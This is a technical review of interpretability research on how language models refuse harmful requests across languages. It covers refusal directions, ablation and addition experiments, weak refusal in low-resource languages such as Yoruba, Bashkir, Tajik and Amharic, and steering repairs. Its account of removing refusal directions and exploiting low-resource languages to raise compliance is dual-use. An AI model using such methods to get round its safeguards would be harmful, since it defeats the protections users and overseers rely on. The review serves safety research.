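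The researchers' claim concerns safety-aligned languages, those in which a given model reliably refuses harmful requests. They added the English, German and Thai directions to Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. In most languages, compliance fell to nearly zero whichever direction they added. In Gemma, adding the English direction reduced it to 0% in most languages.

They tested the Chinese direction only by removing it, and they also removed each of the other three. Removing any one of the four greatly weakened refusals in all the safety-aligned languages. If a model used a separate mechanism to refuse in Arabic, it should have kept refusing in Arabic after losing a direction calculated from German requests.

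The directions were also nearly parallel. Wang and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity between each language's refusal direction and the harmful-harmless difference in the other languages, and found it consistently high around the layer from which they extracted the direction. Their heatmaps show this pattern clearly but don't give exact values.

Some of this similarity may come from the test material. Every language has translations of the same requests, so any accidental difference between the harmful and harmless groups recurs in all 14 languages. If the harmful requests are usually longer, for example, part of each direction may represent length, and that part would be similar across languages even if refusal were not. This objection applies less to the addition test, because a model shouldn't refuse a harmless request just because it represents the request as longer.

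"Universal" here means shared across the languages of one model. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) studied English and Chinese in LLaDA, a model that writes by filling in masked words rather than working from left to right. The direction that worked best in LLaDA had no measurable effect on refusals when the researchers transferred it to Llama 3 8B. Each model develops its own arrangement of hidden states during training, so the same direction can represent something different in another model.

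### The Yoruba exception

Yoruba was an exception. Adding the English direction to Gemma reduced compliance in Yoruba only from 58% to 28%. Adding the German or Thai direction also left compliance higher in Yoruba than in other languages.

The direction calculated from Yoruba requests also transferred poorly to other languages in Llama and Qwen, which complied with 83% and 74% of harmful Yoruba requests. It transferred better in Gemma, which refused harmful Yoruba requests more often. So whether Yoruba shares the signal seems to depend partly on the model.

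The size of the exception is uncertain. Aziz and colleagues measured a refusal rate for Gemma in Yoruba that would imply only 33.4% compliance before any intervention. WildGuard also had to classify Yoruba answers from machine translations, which could have obscured some refusals.

### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba may not be typical of low-resource languages, so Ivanova repeated the tests on a larger model, Qwen2.5 14B, with Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language of Russia) and Tajik. The table shows compliance before and after adding the English direction, with the earlier Yoruba result for comparison. The last column gives the drop as a share of the original compliance rate. For Belarusian, this is (24.7 − 1) ÷ 24.7, or 96%.

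| Language | Model | Before | After | Drop in points | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | Qwen2.5 14B | 24.7% | 1% | 24 | 96% |
| Bashkir | Qwen2.5 14B | 87.9% | 41% | 47 | 53% |
| Tajik | Qwen2.5 14B | 92.0% | 43% | 49 | 53% |
| Yoruba | Gemma 2 9B | 58% | 28% | 30 | 52% |

Ivanova concludes that the English direction has only a limited ability to impose refusals in Bashkir and Tajik. That holds for the share removed, but the effect in percentage points was about twice as large as in Belarusian. The English direction evidently affects the later layers when the request is in Bashkir or Tajik.

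The later layers may even respond just as strongly. Adding a vector moves every hidden state by the same amount, so if harmful Tajik requests start further from the point at which the model refuses, fewer of them will reach it. The remaining 43% could reflect this greater distance, a weaker response in the later layers, or both. Repeating the test at several vector strengths would help distinguish these explanations.

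For all these languages, the published results from adding the direction cover only harmful requests. They show that the direction controls refusal, but not that the model still answers harmless requests.

Belarusian may have benefited from its closeness to Russian, but Tajik didn't benefit in the same way from its closeness to Persian, perhaps because the two are written in different scripts. These explanations are speculative, since the experiment involved one model and three languages. Ivanova checked the machine translations using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian, and she was least confident about the Bashkir ones.

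*Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) also found partial transfer. Its intervention used only English hidden states and increased refusals in Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and Igala in some of the four models tested, which had 7 to 70 billion parameters. The outcome depended on each model's baseline rate. Below 15% there was little room for improvement, and above 60% the intervention had the opposite effect.

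The boundary of the safety-aligned group is also blurry. Wang and colleagues highlight compliance above 10%, and Ivanova treats 10% as their cut-off. By that standard, German (13.5%), Chinese (14.9%) and Thai (21.0%) fall outside the group in Qwen2.5 7B, yet their refusal directions worked well in that model. Thai's rate in that model is close to the 24.7% for Belarusian in the 14B model. The evidence fits a gradual weakening of the shared signal across languages better than a sharp split between two groups.

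### Directions calculated from Bashkir and Tajik

A direction calculated from English may work in Tajik even if one calculated from Tajik does not work in any language. Ivanova also calculated directions from the three new languages, but tested them only by removing them. Because the model rarely refused in some languages, she measured the share of existing refusals that disappeared.

The Belarusian direction worked well in English and Belarusian, moderately in Tajik, and slightly in Bashkir. Ivanova concludes that the Bashkir and Tajik directions had no reliable effect in any language, including their own. Removing the Bashkir direction barely changed refusals in English, and the model then refused Bashkir requests somewhat more often.

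Her figures for Tajik are less clear-cut. Removing the Tajik direction eliminated about 63% of refusals in Belarusian and 30% in English. Removing it did not work in Tajik itself and had almost no effect in Bashkir, but the model had refused only 8% and 12% of harmful requests in those languages, so there were few refusals to remove. The description "no reliable effect" fits the Bashkir direction, but the Tajik direction seems to contain part of the shared signal.

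Removing the English direction eliminated most of the few refusals in Bashkir and Tajik. When the model refuses in these languages, it seems to rely largely on the signal it uses in English. The directions derived from Bashkir and Tajik requests may therefore have failed mainly because the signal is hard to find from those requests, rather than because the model doesn't use it.

Ivanova found that the Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to the English one, with a cosine similarity of about −0.01, at the layer from which she took the English direction. Similarity was higher in later layers for Bashkir and in earlier layers for Tajik. The model may represent the same distinction in these languages at a different stage of processing, where a test designed around English would miss it.

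### How the choice of requests affects the result

Before calculating each direction, Wang and colleagues discarded the harmful requests that the model was not inclined to refuse. They first identified tokens that typically begin a refusal in each language, such as "I" or "Sorry" in English. If *p* is the total probability that the model gives to these tokens at the start of its answer, the refusal score is

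log *p* − log(1 − *p*)

The score is negative when *p* is below 50%, and they dropped every harmful request with a negative score. This makes sense if the aim is to find the signal that accompanies refusals, but selecting requests by their outcome could make the directions look more parallel than they otherwise would.

As an invented example, suppose that each hidden state has two numbers, the first for refusal and the second for something specific to the language, and that the English direction is (1, 0). In a poorly aligned language, the average harmless state is (0, 0). The model answers eight of every ten harmful requests, which have the state (0.5, 2), and refuses the other two, which have the state (4, 2).

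| Harmful requests included | Average state | Cosine similarity to English |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | (1.2, 2) | 0.51 |
| Only the two refused | (4, 2) | 0.89 |

The filter makes the refusal signal in this language look nearly parallel to the one in English, although most harmful requests in the language hardly activate it. A similarity of 0.89 would support the claim that the model refuses in this language much as it does in English, but it would not show that harmful requests in the language usually trigger the signal.

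This objection is weak for languages in which the model refuses nearly all harmful requests. Gemma complied with only 1.4% of harmful requests in German, so the filter probably removed few German requests, and selection is unlikely to explain the similarity between German and English. The objection matters most for languages such as Yoruba.

Filtering can also cause the opposite problem. When few requests remain, their average is noisy, and the direction may look less parallel than it really is. If the true difference between harmful and harmless requests has length *s*, and the error in the estimate has length *e* and is at right angles to it, the cosine similarity between the estimated and true directions is

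*s* ÷ √(*s*² + *e*²)

The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of requests. If it is 0.3 times *s* with 128 requests, the similarity is 0.96. With ten requests, the error would be about 1.07 times *s*, and the similarity would fall to 0.68. If the true difference were also half as long, the similarity would be 0.42. A poorly aligned language is likely to have both a weak signal and few refused requests from which to estimate it.

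Ivanova followed the same procedure. The model refused only 8% of requests in Tajik, so finding 128 refused requests would take a pool of about 1,600 if the refusal score agreed with WildGuard. Some requests that pass the filter may not have been refused. For example, the opening token for Yoruba in Qwen2.5 7B was "Mo", meaning "I", which can also begin an ordinary answer.

Researchers could check for noise by calculating each direction twice, from separate halves of the requests. If the two Bashkir directions differed from each other as much as from the English ones, noise would be the likely cause. If they matched each other but not the English ones, Bashkir would have its own direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) used separate samples in this way to check the stability of directions for different kinds of refusal. Noise alone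 is unlikely to explain why the Bashkir direction resembles the English one in later layers.

### More than one direction for refusal

Studies suggest that refusal may not depend on a single internal signal even within one language. Joad and colleagues calculated 11 directions from sets of requests that a model might decline for different reasons. Some requests were harmful, some lacked necessary information, and others required abilities the model doesn't have. The cosine similarity between directions was typically only 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were nearly perpendicular.

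They then added each direction to Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. They tested 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, chosen so that each model initially refused half of each group. Almost every direction raised both refusal rates to nearly 100%. The direction calculated from hate speech made Gemma refuse every request, and the one from incomplete requests made it refuse 92% of the harmful requests and 94% of the harmless ones. The directions differed mainly in the wording of the refusals. Some produced warnings about harm or illegality, and others produced statements that the model wasn't human or didn't understand.

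However, removing a direction calculated from one kind of refusal often left other kinds partly intact, while removing one averaged over all 11 sets affected refusals much more broadly. To explain this, Joad and colleagues broke the hidden states down into simpler features. They found a small core of features common to the different kinds of refusal, and many others that appeared in only one or a few kinds.

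Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions without averaging hidden states. They used an optimisation method to look for any vector that increased refusals when added and reduced them when removed, with little effect on other answers. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found whole regions of such vectors, which they call cones. A cone contains every combination

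λ₁*b*₁ + λ₂*b*₂ + … + λₙ*b*ₙ

in which the vectors *b* are at right angles to each other, no λ is negative, and at least one is above zero. The researchers found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, although the directions became less effective on average as they added dimensions. Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models supported cones with more dimensions.

Directions at right angles can still affect each other, because later layers can mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one direction could weaken another at right angles to it. They then searched for directions that did not affect each other and found several in each model, which suggests that refusal involves more than one mechanism.

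These results mean that transfer between languages doesn't show that their refusal directions are parallel. Two directions in the same cone can be at right angles and still both control refusal, so a German direction that works in Thai could differ considerably from the Thai one. This may also be why the Tajik direction affected Belarusian refusals despite having little similarity to the English direction at the layer where Ivanova compared them.

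The evidence supports at most a shared core of the refusal signal across languages. All the cross-lingual tests studied refusals of harmful requests, and each reduced the signal to one average direction per language. A low-resource language could share the dominant direction with English but lack some of the others. The model might then refuse blatantly harmful requests in that language but miss kinds of harm that depend on the missing directions. Neither Joad and colleagues nor Wollschläger and colleagues compared languages, so this possibility remains untested.

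### Why a shared direction does not mean equal refusal

Even perfectly parallel refusal directions would not guarantee similar refusal rates across languages. Wang and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of harmful requests in English, 11.9% in Chinese and 29.2% in Korean, although the refusal directions in these languages were nearly parallel.

Cosine similarity compares only the directions of vectors, but whether a model refuses a request depends on the request's harm score, which is how far the request's hidden state extends along the refusal direction. In this simplified example, the model refuses any request with a harm score above 5, and the average scores in the table are invented.

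| Language | Harmless requests | Harmful requests | Outcome for an average harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 10 | Refusal |
| Language A | 0 | 4 | Compliance |
| Language B | −6 | 4 | Compliance |

In all three languages, harmful requests differ from harmless ones in exactly the same direction, so the cosine similarities are 1. But the model fails to refuse in languages A and B. In language A, the difference is too small for the average harmful request to reach the threshold. In language B, the difference is as large as in English, but every request scores 6 points lower than in English.

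Adding the refusal direction would raise all the scores equally. An increase of 3 would bring the average for harmful requests to 7 in both languages and leave the harmless averages below 5. An increase of 6 would bring the harmful average to 10 in both languages, but the harmless average would be 0 in language B and 6 in language A, so the model would also refuse harmless requests in language A. A lower compliance rate after adding the direction therefore can't show how well the model tells harmful requests from harmless ones in that language.

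Real requests also vary around these averages. Models often separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly in languages other than English. In those languages, Wang and colleagues found that the harmful requests the models answered lay between the harmless requests and the harmful ones they refused. They locate this problem at the stage where the model triggers a refusal, after it has recognised the harm. A shared refusal direction does not guarantee that a model recognises harm equally well in every language.

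## Whether models fail to recognise harm or fail to act on it

A model that answers a harmful request in Swahili may have failed to recognise the harm, or recognised it but failed to refuse, and its answer alone doesn't show which. Three studies have looked for the cause in models' hidden states, and their results are hard to reconcile.

### Poor separation outside English

Wang and colleagues argue that models separate harmful from harmless requests too weakly outside English. They measured this with the silhouette score. For each request, let *a* be the average distance from its hidden state to those in its own group (harmful or harmless), and *b* the average distance to those in the other group. The request's score is

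(*b* − *a*) ÷ the larger of *a* and *b*

and the silhouette score is the average over all requests. It is near 1 when both groups are tight and far apart, and near 0 when they overlap. The table sets the scores beside the compliance rates that Wang and colleagues measured.

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B: silhouette | Compliance | Qwen2.5 7B: silhouette | Compliance | Gemma 2 9B: silhouette | Compliance |
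|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.50 | 1.9% | 0.39 | 9.6% | 0.31 | 0.4% |
| German | 0.22 | 3.5% | 0.24 | 13.5% | 0.29 | 1.4% |
| Chinese | 0.23 | 11.9% | 0.20 | 14.9% | 0.28 | 3.1% |
| Thai | 0.24 | 10.0% | 0.21 | 21.0% | 0.28 | 4.5% |
| Yoruba | 0.32 | 82.9% | 0.29 | 74.0% | 0.23 | 56.6% |

English has the highest score in every model, as their account predicts, but Yoruba does not fit it. In Llama, Yoruba scores 0.32 and German only 0.22, yet Llama complied with about 24 times as many harmful requests in Yoruba as in German. Qwen shows the same reversal, and Yoruba has the lowest score only in Gemma.

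Wang and colleagues explain that Yoruba's harmful requests form a compact group that is still poorly separated from the harmless ones. The silhouette score measures separation relative to spread, so a language can score well with a small gap if its requests also vary little. For example, if a request's average distance is 4 to the rest of its own group and 5 to the other group, its score is 0.2, and halving both distances leaves the score unchanged. But a small gap is still enough to tell the two groups apart when the requests vary little. Yoruba's score in Llama therefore suggests that the model does distinguish harmful Yoruba requests from harmless ones, and that something else stops it from refusing them.

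Their evidence from individual requests is stronger. They tested six languages, including Thai and Korean, but none was low-resource. They took harmful requests that a model had answered and shifted the model's hidden states by the average difference between refused and answered harmful requests. The models then refused 75 to 100% of these requests. In these languages, the answered requests seem to fall just short of triggering a refusal.

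### Harm scores that are too low

Aziz and colleagues argue that models often represent harm in low-resource languages but don't act on it. They calculated a single refusal direction by pooling ten high-resource languages, and used it to give every request in their 23 languages a harm score. They calculated the AUC, which is the probability that a random harmful request scores above a random harmless one.

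Most languages had an AUC above 0.85, and the weakest results were still far above the 0.5 expected by chance. For several combinations of model and language, the AUC was high even though the model refused fewer than half of the harmful requests. The direction could not have separated harmful from harmless requests unless the hidden states contained some information about harm.

However, in all three models, harmful requests had lower average harm scores in the low-resource tier, so fewer of them fell in the range where models usually refuse. To test whether this matters, Aziz and colleagues added the direction to the hidden states in amounts from 0 to 3, in steps of 0.25. In Qwen, refusals rose in every tier, but lower-resource tiers needed a larger amount to reach their peak, as would be expected if their requests started further below the point of refusal.

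The title of their paper says that low-resource failures are "not representation failures", but they conclude only that a complete absence of information about harm cannot explain many of the failures.

### How little of the English gap remains

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, found much less in common between languages. They translated Do-Not-Answer, an English set of harmful requests, into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, and native speakers corrected the translations. For each language they calculated *r*, the average hidden state of harmful requests minus that of harmless ones, and compared it with the English refusal direction:

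retained component = (*r* in the other language · *r* in English) ÷ (*r* in English · *r* in English) × 100

A value of 100% means the gap between harmful and harmless requests, measured along the English direction, is as large as it is in English. The table gives results for directly translated requests at layer 16.

| Language | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twi | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |
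| Hausa | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% |
| Amharic | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |
| Swahili | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% |

Eleven of the twelve values are below 10%, and six are negative. The exception is Swahili in Llama.

The retained component equals the cosine similarity between a language's harmful-harmless difference and the English one, multiplied by their relative length. It can therefore be low because the difference is short or because it points in a different direction. For Swahili in Llama, the cosine similarity is 0.46 and the difference is 59% as long as the English one, which gives a retained component of 27%. Across all twelve pairs, the relative lengths are 28 to 60%. The hidden states of harmful and harmless requests therefore differ considerably in these languages, but mostly in directions almost at right angles to the English difference.

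Oppong and colleagues conclude that the models encode the harmful content without passing it to the mechanism that triggers refusals. The geometry alone doesn't establish this, because a geometric difference between two groups of requests may have nothing to do with harm. Their example of a model that understood a request but failed to refuse it is also doubtful. The paper's text describes Mistral's reply to a harmful Swahili request as coherent and compliant, but according to the note printed with the example, the model failed to understand one version of the request and only partly understood the other.

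### Relating the measures

An invented example shows how far these results can be compatible. Suppose that a model refuses any request with a harm score above 6. In English, harmful requests average 10 and harmless ones 2, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. If the scores follow a bell curve and both groups have the same spread *s*, then

AUC = Φ((harmful average − harmless average) ÷ (*s*√2))

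where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*.

| Language | Harmful average | Harmless average | Spread | AUC | Retained component | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10 | 2 | 1 | almost 1 | 100% | almost 100% |
| Language A | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 37.5% | 2% |
| Language B | 1.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 10% | almost 0% |
| Language C | 1.8 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.97 | 10% | almost 0% |

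In language A, the gap is 3 points, 37.5% of the 8-point gap in English. The two groups still hardly overlap, so the AUC is 0.98. But the average harmful request is two standard deviations below the threshold, so the model refuses only about 2% of harmful requests. Aziz and colleagues describe this pattern.

Languages B and C have the same averages, and both retain 10% of the English gap. The model separates the groups poorly in B and almost perfectly in C, because scores vary much less in C. A language can therefore retain only 10% of the gap and still have a high AUC, if the spread of scores also shrinks. Oppong and colleagues do not report spreads, but Wang and colleagues describe a compact Yoruba group, which suggests that spreads can shrink.

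### What scale cannot explain

A change of scale cannot explain the negative values. In Llama, the retained component for Amharic is −7.4%, which on the scale of the example puts the average harmful request about 0.6 points below the average harmless one. The AUC would then be 0.34 with a spread of 1 and 0.08 with a spread of 0.3, so a narrower spread makes the conflict worse. A few extreme requests could pull the average down while most harmful requests still scored higher, but this is unlikely to have happened in six of the twelve cases.

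The models can't be the cause. Both studies tested Amharic and Swahili in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

Oppong and colleagues used layer 16 throughout, while Aziz and colleagues used layer 10 in Llama and layer 15 in Qwen. The six-layer difference in Llama could matter. In Qwen the difference is only one layer, yet the retained components for Amharic and Swahili are still slightly negative.

The studies also used different directions. Aziz and colleagues took theirs from ten languages pooled together, while Oppong and colleagues used English alone. When Aziz and colleagues compared the two kinds, removing the pooled direction reduced refusals more than removing the English one in Qwen and Gemma, but by about the same amount in Llama. The pooled direction may therefore capture something in Qwen that the English one misses, but this does little to explain the Amharic result in Llama.

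That leaves the prompts as the most plausible cause. Aziz and colleagues used translations of the same harmful and harmless requests in every language. Oppong and colleagues took their harmless texts from a different source for almost every language. The English texts came from a collection of prompts for safety research, the Twi texts from a corpus of translated sentences, and the rest from Aya, a multilingual instruction dataset, or an Amharic version of it. The harmless texts may therefore differ from the harmful requests in topic, length or style, and these differences may not be the same in Twi as in English.

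Such differences can distort both measures. Suppose that 6 points of the 8-point English gap reflect harm and 2 reflect style, perhaps because the harmful requests are blunter. Suppose also that in Amharic harm contributes 1 point, but style contributes −1.6 because the harmless texts are blunter than the harmful ones. The Amharic gap is then −0.6, which gives a retained component of −7.5%, even though the model registers some harm.

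When the same prompts are translated into every language, the error is in the opposite direction. The 2 points for style would recur in each translation, and a gap of 2 with a spread of 1 gives an AUC of 0.92 even if the model registers no harm at all. The high AUCs could therefore overstate how well models recognise harm, while the retained components could understate it.

### Harmless requests that look harmful

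In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) tested whether the choice of harmless requests inflates AUC. They trained a probe (a simple classifier that reads hidden states) only on English requests and applied it to nine other languages. In the easy test, the harmful requests came from AdvBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, two of the sources that Aziz and colleagues used. The two sets differ so much in form that a classifier using only request length reaches an AUC of 0.69. In the hard test, both sets came from XSTest, which pairs harmful requests with similarly worded harmless ones. Length alone gives an AUC of 0.53 on this test, close to chance.

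They used Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B, a multilingual model from Cohere. The table shows seven of the ten languages.

| Language | Qwen, easy | Qwen, hard | Aya, easy | Aya, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| French | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Chinese | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Hindi | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Telugu | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
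| Swahili | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| Amharic | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.91 | 0.55 |

The easy test reproduces the result of Aziz and colleagues and shows that English data alone is enough to get it. In the hard test, the probe remains accurate in French but is barely better than guessing in Amharic. For one model and one language, changing the prompts lowered the AUC from 0.98 to 0.56. This makes it much more plausible that prompts caused the disagreement with Oppong and colleagues.

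Aziz and colleagues also tried other harmful requests, including those in MultiJail, which native speakers had translated. One classifier based on Gemma's hidden states reached 93% balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on harmful and on harmless requests. But the harmless requests still came from Alpaca, so this result doesn't answer the objection.

Translation quality doesn't seem to explain the drop in AUC. Balani and Panda translated the requests back into English and scored how closely the letters matched the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese all scored about 68, but Qwen's AUC fell by 0.21 in Telugu, 0.04 in Arabic and 0.02 in Vietnamese. Word fragmentation may be part of the cause, since Qwen needs about eight tokens of Telugu for each English word. But Hindi needs slightly more tokens than Amharic in Qwen, and its AUC fell far less. Nine languages are too few to separate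 the effect of fragmentation from that of a language's resources.

Back-translation could miss errors in translating words with two meanings. XSTest's harmless requests often use such words, as in a question about how to kill the lights. A translation program may choose the Amharic word for killing a person, and translating it back produces "kill" again. The Amharic request would then be strange or threatening, and the probe's scoring it as harmful would be correct. Native speakers would have to check the translations to rule this out.

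In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) avoided wordplay. They replaced only the harmful phrases in 385 harmful requests, keeping sentence structure and length the same, and then translated both versions. They trained a separate probe in each language rather than applying an English one. In Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B, the probes' AUC was at least 0.85 for languages in their upper three tiers, which include Hindi and Swahili. In Yoruba and Zulu, it was close to chance in the later layers.

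A probe trained on Swahili can use any difference between harmful and harmless Swahili requests, while a probe trained on English detects only differences along the direction it learned. The contrast between the two studies suggests that some of the information about harm in Swahili lies in a different direction from the English signal. Ifebi and colleagues found that a language's harm direction is less similar to the English one when the language has fewer resources, and in the lowest-resource tier the two are nearly at right angles. This matches the geometry Oppong and colleagues found, and may explain why these models answer harmful Swahili requests so often. If later layers learned from English which direction should trigger a refusal, they may not respond to harm represented in another direction.

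The probes may still overstate how well the model recognises harm. AdvBench prompts repeat a few themes, so a Swahili probe could score well by learning the words for weapons and hacking, even if the model has no general representation of harm in Swahili.

### Failures that remain after adding the direction

Aziz and colleagues also tried to sort individual failures by cause. Their remedy uses a classifier to predict from the hidden state whether a request is harmful, and adds the refusal direction if the classifier labels it harmful. They adjusted the classifier with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each of six low-resource languages, then examined the harmful requests that the models still answered. In each case, either the classifier had labelled the request harmless, or the model had answered despite the added refusal direction.

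| Model | Still answered, of 3,432 | Classifier error | Answered despite the added direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1,281 | 32.2% | 67.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 315 | 93.7% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,786 | 49.7% | 50.3% |

These shares are easy to misread because the models' failure totals differ so much. Classifier errors account for 93.7% of Gemma's remaining failures, but they occur on only 8.6% of its harmful requests. In Llama, they account for only half of the remaining failures but occur on 25.9% of harmful requests. Information about harm therefore seems easier to find in Gemma than in Llama.

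A classifier error does not reliably show that the model failed to recognise harm, because the model's later layers may use information that the researchers' classifier ignores. Similarly, a model that answers a harmful request despite the added direction has not necessarily recognised the harm and failed to act on it. In all three models, the harmful requests that were still answered were closer to the classifier's boundary, on average, than those that the added direction corrected, so many of them may be borderline cases.

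Qwen's Amharic results show the difficulty with the other category. The classifier labelled 83.6% of harmful Amharic requests as harmful, but Qwen still answered 52.1% of all the harmful Amharic requests after the direction was added. Qwen may be unable to turn the signal into a refusal in Amharic. It may also be unable to write Amharic well enough to refuse, since the judge counted garbled replies as answers. Native speakers who read Qwen's output for Oppong and colleagues reported severely corrupted Amharic script.

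### Why one direction cannot separate recognition from refusal

Aziz and colleagues, Oppong and colleagues, and Balani and Panda build their main measure from examples in English or other well-resourced languages, where models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. Because harm and refusal occur together in these examples, the average difference between the harmful and harmless requests reflects both harm and refusal.

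In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025; not the team that developed MPO) distinguished recognising harm from refusing, in English. They studied harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. They recorded hidden states at the last token of the request and at the last token of the fixed text that a chat program inserts between the request and the reply. At the end of the request, the hidden states for answered harmful requests mostly resembled those for other harmful requests. At the end of the inserted text, they resembled those for harmless requests that the model had answered. The hidden state mainly reflects harm at the first position and whether the model is about to refuse at the second.

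They then checked that the directions from the two positions have different effects. After a harmless request, they added a question asking whether the request could cause harm. The correct answer was no. When they shifted the hidden states along the direction from the end of the request, the models tended to answer yes, as if the request were harmful. The models still answered no when the shift was along the refusal direction, taken from just before the reply, which made them more negative without changing their judgement of the request.

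The low-resource results from Wang and colleagues, Balani and Panda, and Ifebi and colleagues all come from hidden states recorded just before the reply, where the refusal signal dominates. If a model isn't about to refuse a harmful Swahili request, those states could show weak separation between harmful and harmless requests even if its hidden states had encoded the harm a few tokens earlier. Balani and Panda say their probe measures harm and not refusal, but its position makes that doubtful. When a model goes on to answer, a high AUC at that position is stronger evidence that it recognised the harm, because the harm signal is present without a refusal to strengthen it.

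Splitting the scores for language A in the worked example gives information that a single score does not. Suppose each harm score is the sum of a harm part and a refusal part. In English, harmful requests average 5 + 5 and harmless ones average 1 + 1. In language A, harmless requests average 0.5 + 0.5.

| Possible cause in language A | Harm part of harmful requests | Refusal part | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
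| The model registers harm but doesn't act | 3.5 | 0.5 | 4 |
| The model registers harm weakly | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The top row shows a failure to act, since the harm gap is three-quarters of its English size but the refusal gap is zero. The bottom row shows a failure to recognise harm, with both gaps at 37.5% of their English size. The two rows still have the same total score and retained component, and the same AUC if the spreads are equal.

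Adding the refusal direction doesn't resolve this, because it raises both parts at once and can make a model refuse even harmless requests.

### An experiment that would decide

A decisive test would apply the method of Zhao and colleagues to low-resource languages. Native speakers would write pairs of harmful and harmless requests in similar wording, with the same pairs in English. Researchers would first check that the model understands the requests, which can't be assumed. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) reports that four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters recovered 99.2% of the goals in English but 10.0 to 48.4% in four lower-resource languages.

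Researchers would then calculate a harm direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction just before the reply, using English requests for which harm and refusal don't coincide. For each harmful Swahili request that the model answers, they would measure the hidden state's values along both directions. Finally, they would replace only the harm value in the Swahili hidden state with the value from the English version and check whether the model refuses, then repeat the test with only the refusal value. The results would differ depending on why the model failed to refuse.

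| Cause | Harm value at the end of the Swahili request | Probe trained on Swahili | Effect of copying the English harm value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't register harm | Low | Near chance | Restores refusal |
| The model represents harm in another direction | Low | Accurate | Restores refusal |
| The model registers harm but doesn't act on it | Close to English | Accurate | Little change |

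In the last case, only copying the refusal value should help. The test would need harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones throughout, to check that the copied values don't make the model refuse everything. It would also need speakers of each language to read the replies, so that garbled text isn't counted as a failure to act. On present evidence, at least in Qwen, a failure to act is more likely in Swahili and a failure to recognise harm is more likely in Amharic.

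Researchers can't run this test on commercial models whose hidden states they can't see, but they could ask such a model, in Swahili, whether a request it had just answered could cause harm. If it said yes, it can recognise the harm when asked, though it might not have done so while answering.

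## Repairs that use what languages already share

If a model already represents harm in Swahili but doesn't refuse harmful requests, a developer should be able to restore refusals with few Swahili examples by changing how the model uses that representation. If the representation is missing, the same change should do little, or make the model refuse harmless requests as well. Four recent methods test this. One alters hidden states while the model runs, two train the model to exploit the overlap between languages, and one calculates new weights directly.

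### Strengthening refusal for requests judged harmful

Aziz and colleagues had found that harmful requests in low-resource languages often have harm scores too low to trigger a refusal. Their repair raises the scores, but only for requests that a classifier judges harmful. It has five steps:

1. Calculate a refusal direction in each of the ten high-resource languages, from 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests per language.
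2. Turn the ten directions into ten perpendicular axes, and record where each request's hidden state lies along them. This reduces several thousand numbers to ten.
3. Train a logistic regression, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the ten numbers, to separate harmful from harmless requests. The training data are the high-resource requests plus 32 harmful and 32 harmless ones in the target language.
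4. Use the same data to choose a threshold above which the classifier labels a request harmful.
5. When a new request exceeds the threshold, add λ times the pooled high-resource refusal direction to its hidden states at one middle layer.

The strength λ is calculated from harm scores in the high-resource languages. It is the score that a quarter of harmful requests exceed, minus the score that a quarter of harmless requests fall below. For the English scores in the previous section's worked example, λ would be about 9.3. In language A, the score of an average harmful request would rise from 4 to 13.3, far above the refusal threshold of 6. An average harmless request would also exceed the threshold, rising from 1 to 10.3. Adding the direction therefore makes refusal likely for any request, and only the classifier keeps refusals selective.

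The table gives average refusal rates in the six low-resource languages, for harmful requests first and harmless ones second.

| Model | No intervention | High-resource examples only | With 32 + 32 target-language examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28.8 / 13.5 | 55.0 / 16.4 | 62.7 / 20.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.3 / 10.1 | 84.3 / 8.7 | 90.8 / 11.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.5 / 5.9 | 24.3 / 5.2 | 48.0 / 6.5 |

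On average across the three models, refusal of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2% and refusal of harmless requests from 9.8% to 12.7%, so selectivity rose from about 34 to 54.5 points. Aziz and colleagues also adapted two earlier steering methods to the same examples. CAST, the better one, scored 33.6, no improvement over the unmodified models. AdaSteer scored only 6.8 because it made the models refuse more than half of harmless requests.

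### What the target-language examples add

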